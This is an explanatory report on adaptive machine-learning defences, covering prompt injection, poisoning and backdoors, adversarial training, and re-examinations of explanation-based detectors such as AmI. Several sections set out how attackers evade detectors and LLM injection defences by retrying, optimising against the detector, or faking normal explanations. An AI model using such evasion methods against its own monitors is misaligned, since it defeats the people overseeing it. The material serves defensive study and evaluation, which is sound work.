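# Adaptive defences that use reinforcement learning and explanations, and the new weaknesses they can create

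## What adaptive defences are and how they can fail

An adaptive defence protects a machine-learning system by changing its model, inputs or responses as attacks arrive or evolve. A spam filter that retrains on last week's mail is one example. A static defence, such as a fixed list of forbidden words, stays as it was when deployed.

People build adaptive defences because attackers change their methods, and a fixed defence will eventually face an attack that its designers did not foresee. Recent designs often use reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and reward. The program can generate attacks for a defender to train on, or choose the defender's response. Many designs also use explanation tools, which score how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. Those scores can flag suspect inputs, guide training or justify an action. These additions also give attackers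 new targets. An attacker can corrupt what a defence learns or deliberately trigger its responses.

### Attacks on inputs, training data and prompts

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For example, an attacker can shift the brightness of each pixel in a photograph of a cat by an amount too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly will label it a truck. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, noted that such changes fooled the best image networks of the time with high probability.

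Poisoning corrupts the data a system learns from. Suppose a spam filter retrains every night on the messages that users have marked as wanted. An attacker who opens a few hundred accounts and marks advertisements as wanted can teach the filter to let them through. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023) describes a special case called a backdoor, in which the model behaves normally except on inputs that carry the attacker's trigger.

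Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in a language model's input to make it disobey the people it is working for. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message contains a line telling the assistant to send private files elsewhere. According to *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), such attacks work because language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from the data they read. Refusing the task is a poor response, because the user did nothing wrong and the assistant needs the rest of the email to finish the job.

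*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers all of these attacks and, according to an OECD summary, assesses the limits of the countermeasures to each. Surveys usually sort attacks by when they happen. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for instance, places poisoning during training and adversarial examples during use. An adaptive defence can blur that line, because a system that learns while in use both responds to an input and learns from it.

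### Policy, reward and update

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that observes a situation and acts in it. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. A network defender's policy might map a pattern of alerts to one of three actions: wait, disconnect a machine, or restore it from a backup. The reward is a number that scores the results, perhaps +1 for each hour of normal service and −10 for each stolen file. Because actions can have delayed effects, training tries to maximise the total reward over time, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

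The update is the step that changes the policy. Most methods compare how well an action turned out with how well the policy was already doing. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define this difference as the advantage. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. He and colleagues describe a version that researchers use to train attack generators. If the generator writes four candidate attacks and only one succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the successful candidate an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. The update then makes the successful candidate more likely. Thousands of such updates can cause mode collapse, in which the generator produces variants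 of a few outputs instead of a wide range.

A defender rewarded only when attacks fail can score perfectly by refusing every request. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes a training scheme for language models that prevents this by adding a separate reward for helpful answers to harmless requests. The scheme trains the attacker and defender in turns, keeping one frozen while the other updates. In self-play, the two train against each other at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) uses self-play to train one attacker together with a varied collection of defenders.

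### Attribution

An attribution is an explanation that scores how much each input feature contributed to a model's output. A linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, can illustrate this. For example, a detector could use such a model to give each login session a suspicion score from three features.

| Feature | Weight | This session | Average session | Weight × value | Weight × (value − average) |
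|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed logins | 3 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 9 |
| Megabytes sent out | 0.5 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Known device (1 = yes) | −2 | 1 | 0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| Total | | | | 15 | 9 |

The session scores 15. The weights describe the model in general, and *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls them a global attribution. Multiplying each weight by the feature's value gives that feature's contribution to this session's score, and failed logins contributed 12 of the 15 points. These contributions are measured against an imaginary session in which every feature is zero. If the comparison is instead with an average session, which scores 6, the outgoing data accounts for only 1 point of the 9-point difference, because 10 megabytes is close to normal.

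The choice of baseline can strongly affect attributions. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of two linear models that use height, weight and gender and make the same predictions. With a baseline of zero, being male receives an attribution of 0 if the data code male as 0, and −10 if they code male as 1.

A neural network has no short list of weights to read off, so its users need other methods.

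- The gradient of a score gives, for each input feature, how fast the score would change if that feature changed by a tiny amount.
- LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many altered copies of an input, records the model's output on each, and fits a simple linear model that counts the closest copies most.
- SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, credits each feature with the change in the expected prediction when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known.

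For a linear model with independent features, SHAP gives exactly the values in the last column of the table. For images, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) turned gradients into saliency maps. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that the brightest pixels in such a map are those where a small change would affect the prediction most.

Ribeiro and colleagues show why a defender might want explanations. They explained a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. The accuracy figure alone would not have revealed this. For agents that act over time, the survey by Cheng and colleagues also covers methods that identify the critical steps in a run instead of the critical features.

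Attributions have limits as a security tool, though. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) shows that a linear model and a tree-based model can make identical predictions on held-out data but attribute them to features differently, since a linear model cannot represent an effect that depends on two features jointly. A defender who sets an alarm threshold on one model's attributions may therefore have to reset it after replacing the model, even if accuracy has not changed. Attackers can also use gradients. The fast gradient sign method, a well-known attack, calculates whether increasing or decreasing each pixel's value raises the model's error, then changes every pixel slightly in that direction.

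### The min-max formula

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. Mądry and colleagues put the goal in one line, which for a training set of $n$ examples comes to this:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the input in example $i$, $y_i$ is its correct label, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. In the inner part, the attacker finds the change $\delta_i$ to each input that makes the loss largest, choosing from a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed changes, such as all those that shift no pixel by more than a fixed amount. In the outer part, the trainer chooses $\theta$ to make this worst-case loss, averaged over the $n$ examples, as small as possible. In practice the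 trainer alternates between attacking the current model and updating it on the results.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the best network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way stayed above 89% accurate against their strongest attacks. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, accuracy was 46%.

If the loss is small for every change in $\mathcal{S}$, no attack within $\mathcal{S}$ can work. But nobody can compute the exact maximum loss for a large network, so trainers approximate it by taking a series of small steps that increase the loss, and the guarantee depends on how accurate that approximation is. More importantly, $\mathcal{S}$ includes only the changes the defender expects an attacker to make. A model that withstands tiny changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few.

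### How fast a defence adapts

The fastest adaptation happens on each input. The defence might transform a suspicious picture before classifying it, or a policy might choose a different response to each alert. Attackers can exploit this by probing the defence with inputs and watching how its response varies.

Some defences adapt more slowly, by retraining while in operation. For example, an intrusion detector might retrain every week on the traffic it has seen. Attackers can generate some of that traffic, so they may be able to poison the detector's training data, which would not be possible in this way if the detector were static.

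Developers can also adapt more slowly, between releases. For language-model agents, as described by He and colleagues, developers attack their own model in a closed test environment, train it on the attacks that succeed, and then deploy it. Outsiders have no direct way to corrupt this training, but they can attack a model that doesn't change until the next release, and its resistance depends on which attacks the developers happened to find. Adversarial training is usually done this way. A model trained once and never updated is a static defence, but it becomes part of an adaptive one if the developers repeat the process as attacks evolve.

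### Attacker and defender in a cycle

Adapting can also make a defence unstable. Suppose there are two attacks, A and B, and a defender can tune a detector to either one. The table gives the share of attacks the detector catches.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Detector tuned to A | 90% | 20% |
| Detector tuned to B | 20% | 90% |
| Either tuning, chosen by coin toss each time | 55% | 55% |

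The attackers begin with A, so the defender tunes to A and catches 90% of attacks. The attackers then switch to B, and 80% of attacks get through. When the defender retunes to B, the attackers go back to A, and again 80% get through. In every combination one side gains by switching, so the game has no pure Nash equilibrium, which *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) defines as a state where neither player has any incentive to change strategy.

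How much detection suffers in this chase depends on which side responds faster. If both sides need the same time, the detector has the right tuning half the time and catches 55% on average. If the attackers need one day to switch and the defender needs nine to retune, the detector has the right tuning only one day in ten, and the average falls to 27%.

The defender does better by choosing between the two tunings at random, with equal probability, for each input. Either attack then meets the right tuning half the time, so the detector catches 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55% of it, and the attackers gain nothing by switching. Equal odds also give the defender the best worst-case result. Tuning to A with probability $p$ catches $20 + 70p$ percent of attack A and $90 - 70p$ percent of attack B, and the smaller of the two is largest at $p = 1/2$. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*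 (2016) argues for such mixing in general, because the defender's equilibrium mix limits the worst cost that an attacker can inflict, even an attacker who does not behave rationally. However, 55% is a poor result against attackers who never switch.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar case with adversarial examples. An attacker can make either of two simple classifiers wrong on every input, but when the defender picks between them at random, the best attack causes errors only 75% of the time.

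Two learning systems often fail to settle on the even mix by themselves. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a broad family of learning rules in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. It proves that when the equilibrium requires both sides to mix all their options, as it does here, play keeps returning close to where it started. Only the averages over time settle at the equilibrium, so a detector with a long-run average catch rate of 55% could still catch only 20% in a given week. The proof assumes smooth, continuous learning, whereas real defenders retrain in jumps, so it does not predict how any particular detector will behave. It does show that the cycling is not limited to one badly chosen algorithm.

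The coin toss is also weak against repeated attempts. Its 55% chance of stopping an attack applies to a single attempt by an attacker who cannot see how the coin fell. With five independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.55⁵, or about 95%. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attack reaches its goal. Here it is 45% if researchers count attempts and about 95% if they count test cases with five attempts each, so a reported rate is hard to interpret without knowing which they counted.

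### Would the attack have worked without the defence?

A successful attack on a defended system exploits either a residual weakness, which existed before the defence and which the defence failed to remove, or an introduced weakness, which exists only because of the defence. The weakness is residual if the attack would have worked without the defence.

Sometimes the answer is obvious. Nobody can poison a retraining loop that does not exist, or trick an absent detector into blocking a legitimate user. In other cases it takes a paired experiment, with the same attacks run once against the defended system and once against the undefended one. Suppose that 60 of 100 attacks succeed without the defence and 20 succeed with it. That looks like plain progress, and if all 20 are among the original 60, it is. If 5 of the 20 had failed against the undefended system, the defence has opened something new,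 and the totals hide it. (Where a model's outputs vary by chance, each attack needs several runs before a difference of 5 means anything.)

"Without the defence" also needs a definite meaning. In the cycling example, attack A gets through 80% of the time once the defender has retuned to B. It would always have got through with no detector, so by that comparison the 80% is residual. But it would have got through only 10% of the time if the detector had stayed tuned to A, so by that comparison the retuning caused most of the 80%. The right comparison for judging whether adaptation itself did harm is usually the same defence with adaptation switched off.

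Related work studies how a defence against one risk affects other risks. Duddu and colleagues note that adversarial training, which makes a model harder to fool, also makes it more susceptible to membership inference, an attack that determines whether a particular person's record was in the training data. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) present a software library for measuring such effects, which they call unintended interactions to distinguish them from a defence's intended effect on the risk it targets. Unintended interactions overlap with introduced weaknesses but are not the same, because an unintended interaction can also lower another risk, and an introduced weakness can lie within the very risk the defence was meant to reduce.

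### Attackers who know the defence and keep trying

Stopping a fixed list of old attacks doesn't show that a defence will stop real attackers, who study the defences they face. Researchers also call tests with such attackers "adaptive", which can cause confusion, and He and colleagues observe that the word covers two different things. A defence-aware attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack against it. An iterating attacker, who may also be defence-aware, queries the system repeatedly and uses the responses to improve the attack.

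Defenders have long overestimated how well their defences withstand attackers who adapt to them. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramer, Carlini and colleagues circumvented 13 published defences against adversarial examples, even though the designers had tried to test them against attackers who knew the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere found much the same for language models. They attacked 12 recent defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to extract forbidden output. Most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When the group tuned its attacks to each defence, using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers, the rate rose above 90% for most of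 them.

The attack success rate against one defence rose from a reported 2% on a fixed benchmark to 96% under adaptive attacks in the same setting. The most resistant of four stand-alone detectors still let 71% of attacks through. Against another defence, automated search succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the design and 95% with it, so most of its success did not depend on that knowledge. On a selected subset of cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human testers collectively succeeded in every case.

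These figures come from attackers who spent considerable resources on each defence, so they do not estimate the chance that one careless attempt succeeds. Nasr and colleagues grant that detectors take few resources to deploy and block some unsophisticated attacks. The figures also do not show that the defences made anything worse. In one case, the attackers diverted the defended model to a different task about as well as they could have diverted an undefended one, which suggests that the defence left an existing weakness in place.

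The group adds that this kind of test can never prove a defence robust; testers can only try hard to break it and fail. If the defence is adaptive, they also need to attack the way it adapts. An attacker who makes repeated queries may change the defence as well as learn about it, so a tester who freezes the defence before attacking it will miss every weakness that depends on those changes.

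## Detecting attacks on image classifiers from their explanations

When an adversarial example makes a face-recognition network mistake an actress for somebody else, her eyes, nose and mouth look unchanged, so the wrong answer is unlikely to depend on them. In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) used this observation to build a detector called AmI, which rejects a photograph when the network's answer does not seem to depend on features that a person would recognise.

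AmI by itself is a static defence, because it does not change after deployment. But it assumes that attacked inputs have abnormal explanations, and any adaptive defence that acts on explanations relies on the same assumption. Other researchers have re-examined AmI three times, so it is a good test case for that assumption.

### How AmI compares two versions of a network

A neural network passes numbers through layers of small computing units called neurons, and each neuron's output is called its activation. AmI first finds the neurons tied to each part of the face. For the nose, Tao and colleagues took a photograph, replaced the nose with other people's noses, and kept the neurons whose activations changed by more than the median for their layer. Many of those neurons also respond to other things, so they then pasted the original nose onto other faces and kept only the neurons whose activations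 changed by no more than the median. They call the remaining neurons witnesses, because their activations change with the nose and stay fairly steady when the rest of the face changes.

They swapped in real noses because a blank patch would have revealed which neurons respond to the presence of a nose, and having a nose does not distinguish one person from another. They repeated the procedure on 10 photographs and took a majority vote, then did the same for the mouth and each eye. Layers of 64 to 4,096 neurons yielded fewer than 20 witnesses per feature.

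AmI then runs a second version of the network, with the witnesses strengthened and other neurons weakened. No retraining is involved. A witness with activation $v$ gets the new value

$$v' = \epsilon v + \left(1 - e^{-\frac{v-\min}{\beta\sigma}}\right)v$$

and a non-witness whose activation exceeds the witnesses' mean $\mu$ gets

$$v' = e^{-\frac{v-\mu}{\alpha\sigma}}\,v.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the witnesses' activations in the layer, and $\min$ is the lowest activation. Tao and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 1.15, $\beta$ to 60 and $\alpha$ to 100. With these settings, a witness three standard deviations above the minimum grows by about 20%, and a non-witness three standard deviations above the mean shrinks by about 3%. AmI repeats the adjustment layer by layer. In some layers, it also crops and re-enlarges the non-witness activations to blur fine detail. If the two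 versions of the network then classify the photograph as different people, AmI flags it.

The group tested AmI on VGG-Face, a widely used face-recognition network, with 100 adversarial examples for each of seven kinds of attack. AmI detected 94% of them on average and wrongly flagged 9.91% of ordinary photographs. On 1,000 photographs from a separate collection, it wrongly flagged 8.97%. Feature squeezing, an earlier detector that checks whether the label stays the same after the image is smoothed or its colour depth is reduced, detected 55% and wrongly flagged 23.32%.

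Even the better false-alarm rate would be a burden in practice. If a system received 10,000 genuine photographs and 10 adversarial ones, AmI would reject 991 of the genuine photographs and catch about 9 of the adversarial ones at the published rates.

### An attacker who simply tries again

*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) reports an attack that reduced AmI's detection rate to 0%. The attack ignored AmI while constructing each image. Carlini picked a wrong identity at random, altered the photograph until the original network gave that identity with high confidence, and then checked whether AmI's second version of the network gave the same identity. If it did not, he started again. This eventually worked for every photograph, after a median of 25 attempts.

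Detection rates of 94% and 0% look contradictory, but they count different things. Tao and colleagues counted individual adversarial examples, while Carlini counted photographs for which at least one of any number of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same chance $p$ of getting through, a median of 25 would mean that $(1-p)^{25} \approx 0.5$, which makes $p$ about 2.7%. A detector can therefore stop roughly 97% of attempts and still lose to anyone who keeps trying. (Some photographs are easier to attack than others, so this is only a rough conversion.)

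How much the retries matter depends on where the attacker makes them. AmI's code is public, so an attacker with a copy of the face-recognition network could test images privately and submit only one that works. Against a live system that blocked a user after five rejected images, the same attacker would succeed only about 13% of the time. AmI has no such limit, and adding one would let an attacker lock out a genuine user by submitting bad images in that person's name.

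Carlini also had trouble establishing what AmI was meant to withstand, because the original paper has no threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do and change. Its authors told him privately that an attack should change no pixel by more than 0.01, about a third of the limit in most earlier work. His attack stayed within the 0.01 limit. He expected an attack designed against both versions of the network to need far fewer attempts, but did not build one.

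### One setting for each attack

Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) partly defended AmI in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*. They reproduced Carlini's 0% detection rate with $\beta$ at its default of 60, then changed $\beta$ to 5 and found that AmI caught all four images it had missed. A lower $\beta$ strengthens the witnesses more, so the witness that grew by 20% in the earlier calculation grows by 60% when $\beta$ is 5.

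The same experiments raised doubts about AmI's original results. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) ran the published code with the published settings and got much lower detection rates. They could match the original figures only by choosing $\beta$ separately for each attack.

| Attack | Rate in the original paper | Rate with $\beta$ = 60 | $\beta$ that matches the original |
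|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted patch, first identity as target | 97% | 19% | 8 |
| Pasted patch, next identity as target | 98% | 40% | 8 |
| Fake glasses, first identity as target | 85% | 36% | 19 |
| Fake glasses, next identity as target | 85% | 44% | 16.5 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| Basic iterative method | 90% | 61% | 14 |

A defender has to choose $\beta$ before knowing which attack will come, so rates that require five different values of $\beta$ do not describe any detector someone could deploy.

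AmI's apparent success at $\beta = 5$ also looks weaker in the full counts that Ma and Ye published. They generated 6,705 images with a well-known attack that Carlini had co-designed. With $\beta$ at 5, AmI flagged all 1,320 images that the original network misidentified, but it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 (92%) that the network identified correctly. Those images came from failed attacks, so 92% is not a false-alarm rate for untouched photographs, but a detector that flags nearly everything will also catch the successful attacks. With $\beta$ at 60, the network misidentified only 13 of the 4,264 images counted, and AmI caught 10 of them.

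Ma and colleagues objected that Carlini had counted only AmI's misses. They are right that his 0% is not a detection rate per attempt, but an attacker needs only one miss. Neither they nor Ma and Ye repeated Carlini's attack with $\beta$ set to 5. They re-tested images that had evaded AmI with $\beta$ at 60, which does not show how many retries an attacker would need against the new setting.

AmI's results also varied with the software. On Linux with Caffe, a neural network library, AmI missed all four adversarial examples tested. With PyTorch, another library, it caught two of four on a Mac and two of three on Windows. These counts are very small, and Ma and Ye point out that the Caffe and PyTorch versions of VGG-Face differ in accuracy, so the networks were not identical. Still, a defender could not assume that a value of $\beta$ chosen on one machine would suit another.

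AmI's missed attacks are residual weaknesses. AmI accepts a photograph only when both versions of the network agree, so any wrong identity it accepts is one the original network would have given anyway. Its false alarms are an introduced weakness, because those photographs would not have been rejected without AmI. An attacker could try to cause false alarms by altering a genuine user's photograph until the two versions disagree, but none of the three re-examinations tested this.

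### Attacking the prediction and the explanation together

Other detectors inspect an attribution map, which displays an image's attributions as a picture. Ordinary adversarial examples often produce visibly odd maps. However, the map depends on pixels the attacker controls, so the attacker can choose pixels that produce both a wrong label and a normal-looking map.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, wrote this as a single problem with two terms:

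$$\min_{x}\; L_{\text{label}}(x) + \lambda\, L_{\text{map}}(x) \quad \text{subject to } |x_i - x_{\circ,i}| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i$$

Here $L_{\text{label}}$ is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the attacker's chosen label, so it shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident in that label. $L_{\text{map}}$ is the squared difference between the altered image's map and the map the attacker wants. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the map matters relative to the label. The constraint keeps every pixel of the altered image $x$ within $\varepsilon$ of its value in the original $x_\circ$. The attacker approximates the solution by taking many small steps, as with the inner part of the min-max formula.

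The group tested the attack on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, using two classifiers and four explanation methods. They assumed the attacker had full access to both the classifier and the explanation method. An attack succeeded if the classifier gave the randomly chosen target label, which happened for 96% to 100% of photographs in every combination of classifier and explanation method. An ordinary attack that ignored the map succeeded on 100%, so controlling the map as well lowered the success rate by at most four percentage points.

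The maps were also close to those of the unaltered photographs. Zhang and colleagues measured overlap as the area two maps share divided by the total area they cover together, and treated an overlap above 0.5 as plausible. On one classifier, with an explanation method called MASK, the maps of ordinary adversarial examples had an average overlap of 0.21 with the original maps, and the joint attack raised this to 0.65. With a method called RTS, the joint attack raised the overlap from 0.29 to 0.93.

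Zhang and colleagues also set the target map to a random rectangle or circle, unrelated to the picture, and still obtained the chosen label in at least 99% of cases. The resulting maps were closer to the random shape than to the original map for all four explanation methods. They conclude that an explanation method captures only part of what determines a classifier's output, so an attacker can adjust the rest.

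Some explanation methods constrain the attacker more than others. Integrated gradients, for example, credits each pixel with part of the change in a score between a baseline image and the image under study, and the credits add up to the whole change. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label, take the original photograph $x_\circ$ as the baseline, and let $a_i$ be the credit for pixel $i$ of the altered one. Then

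$$f(x) - f(x_\circ) = \sum_i a_i \le \sum_i |a_i|$$

so an attacker who raises the probability of the wrong label by 0.9 must produce credits whose sizes total at least 0.9. Zhang and colleagues used this total as a stand-in for the difference between the two maps. The bound is loose, however. The photographs had 224 × 224 pixels, so a total of 0.9 could be as little as 0.00002 per pixel, which a detector could easily miss.

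An attack that fooled one explanation method usually did not fool another, so a defender could compare several. The attacker could respond by adding a term for each method to the attack's objective, which Zhang and colleagues left for later work. They did show that adding a term for a detector can help an attack evade it. One version of feature squeezing caught 99% of the joint attacks on RTS, but only 3.4% once the group also optimised against the squeezing, and the maps stayed as convincing as before. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) describes a similar attack on sensor-style data, which changes the classifier's output while preserving the explanation. Some detector designers now test against attacks that try to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time, as in *GraphRectify* (2026).

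In all these cases the wrong label is a residual weakness, because an ordinary attack on the undefended classifier already produced it. An attack can also target the explanation alone. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises results in which a small change to an image leaves the prediction nearly the same but alters the attribution map drastically. This can happen because the output of common networks is made of many flat pieces joined at edges, and a gradient map records only the slope of the piece on which the image lies. A tiny step across an edge barely changes the output, but it can change the slope abruptly. If a system rejects inputs with unusual maps, an attacker can use such a step to have a correctly classified image rejected, a weakness that would not exist without the detector. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) extends targeted manipulation of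 this kind to models that process images and text together.

### Explanations that change without an attacker

A detector that looks for unusual maps must also account for how much maps vary without an attack. LIME chooses its altered copies of an input at random. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) showed in *SAM* that rerunning LIME on the same image with a different random seed can produce a different map.

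The size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. LIME hides whole regions of an image at a time, so someone has to choose how to divide it. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, explained one classifier's decisions about scanned invoices, budgets and forms, and measured how well the rankings of regions agreed between runs, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.43 when a standard algorithm called Quickshift divided the page, 0.79 with another called SLIC, and 0.975 with a plain four-by-four grid. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports fairly stable results on a different measure. With the regions held fixed, ten LIME runs on each of 100 images had an average agreement of 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1. A defender should therefore measure the variation between repeated runs in the exact configuration they will deploy, and set the alarm threshold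 above it.

Bansal and colleagues also found that adding noise to the image or changing the explanation method's settings altered the explanations much less for adversarially trained classifiers. This suggests that classifiers that resist attacks also tend to have stable explanations, but it does not show that training a model to have better explanations will make it resist attacks.

### Using LIME during training

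Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, train a classifier, use LIME to find features that it should not rely on, retrain it to rely on them less, and repeat the process until the results settle. The defence adapts during training, since each round responds to the current model's weaknesses, but the classifier no longer changes once training ends.

The method calls a feature spurious if a reference model, a well-trained ResNet-50, does not treat it as important, but either its LIME score is high or the classifier's output is very sensitive to it. It also calls a feature spurious if its LIME score varies a lot between altered copies of the image. This last test could wrongly flag features, because LIME scores also vary when nothing is wrong with the classifier.

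Wang and colleagues then do three things with the spurious features. They mask them, by multiplying them by zero in the training images. They add a gradient penalty, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$, which is the average squared gradient of the output over the spurious features and makes the classifier less sensitive to them. And they train on adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method. The full training objective is

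$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual classification loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the same loss on the adversarial examples, and $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are weights.

The table shows accuracy under attack. PGD (projected gradient descent) is an attack that takes many small steps instead of one. The number after each attack's name is the largest change allowed. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

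| Images and attack | Baseline | After LIME-guided training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign, 0.01 | 54% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign, 0.03 | 22% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD, 0.01 | 44% | 71% |
| CIFAR-100, fast gradient sign, 0.01 | 30% | 44% |
| CIFAR-100, fast gradient sign, 0.03 | 11% | 25% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD, 0.01 | 23% | 42% |

LIME may have contributed little to these large gains. The method includes adversarial training, which raises accuracy under attack by itself, and Wang and colleagues do not compare their classifier with one that had adversarial training alone. They mention experiments that remove parts of the method but report no figures from them. They also do not explain why the new classifier did better on corrupted images, which should be harder to classify. On images with added noise, blur or bad weather, it averaged 87% under the fast gradient sign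 attack at 0.01, compared with 73% on clean images.

The paper's mathematical guarantee is also weaker than it looks. It uses the classifier's gradients to calculate a minimum size for any change that can alter the prediction, but it leaves out the gradients of the spurious features on the grounds that training has made them small. This can make the minimum too high, because many small gradients can add up. Suppose the correct label leads by 1 point, 1,000 ordinary features each have a gradient of 0.01, and 2,000 spurious features each have a gradient of 0.005. For an attacker who can change every feature by the same amount, the calculated minimum is 1/10, or 0.1, without the spurious features and 1/20, or 0.05, with them.

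Wang and colleagues did not test their method against an attacker who knew about the defence. The one-step fast gradient sign method and PGD are standard attacks that follow the classifier's gradients. A gradient penalty can make such attacks fail without making the classifier robust, which is called gradient masking. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes an extreme case in SABRE, a defence that a leading security conference had accepted. A bug caused the masking, and fixing one line of code reduced accuracy under attack to 0%. Nothing shows that Wang and colleagues' classifier has the same problem, but their CIFAR-10 results at 0.01 would justify a check. PGD lowered the baseline's accuracy by 10 points more than the one-step attack did, but lowered the new classifier's by only about 1 point more. Either real robustness or masking could produce that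 pattern, and attacks that do not use gradients would help to tell them apart.

A related method has somewhat better evidence. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combine adversarial training with penalties for explanation maps that shift under attack or highlight the wrong regions. They compared their classifier with several others, including some trained for robustness, and found that removing any one part of the method reduced either robustness or explanation quality. On one set of photographs, their classifier's accuracy under PGD was 98%, against 77% for the next best. The advantage shrank as attacks grew stronger. On wildlife photographs, its accuracy fell to between 10% and 20% under the largest PGD changes, while most of the other classifiers were near zero. All four reported attacks aimed at the label,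 so the results don't show whether the classifier would withstand the joint attack of Zhang and colleagues.

Most of the attacks that still succeed against these trained classifiers probably exploit residual weaknesses, since the same kinds of attack succeeded more often against the baselines. But attribution-guided training changes the classifier itself, so unlike AmI, it could also cause wrong answers on images that the old classifier got right. In particular, if the reference model in Wang and colleagues' method relies on a misleading cue, such as a background that often appears with one class, the method will treat that cue as legitimate and may suppress better evidence. Finding such cases would take a paired experiment on two classifiers that differ only in the LIME step.

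## Classifiers that adapt while they are being attacked

The LIME-guided classifiers in the previous section stop changing once training ends, so an attacker with a copy of one can study it for as long as necessary. Other defences work at prediction time, either by cleaning each image before classifying it or by adjusting the classifier to suit incoming images.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine adaptive defences in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the classifier and the defence, except the outcomes of any random choices. All nine defences did worse than their designers had reported.

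### Nine defences, measured again

Seven of the nine defences change the image, which researchers call purification. They search for a small correction that improves a score, such as how clean a detector of adversarial examples rates the image. The other two change the calculation inside the network. One adds corrections to the activations to bring them closer to the patterns that ordinary images produce, and the other passes them through a layer designed to settle into a stable state.

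The table shows accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, with and without each defence. The last column compares the time per prediction with that of the undefended classifier.

| What the defence does | Reported | Re-measured | Without the defence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles features into a stable state | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Raises the loss summed over all labels | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
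| Raises confidence in the first answer | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Makes the image look clean to a separate detector | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Restores structure shared by altered copies of the image | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
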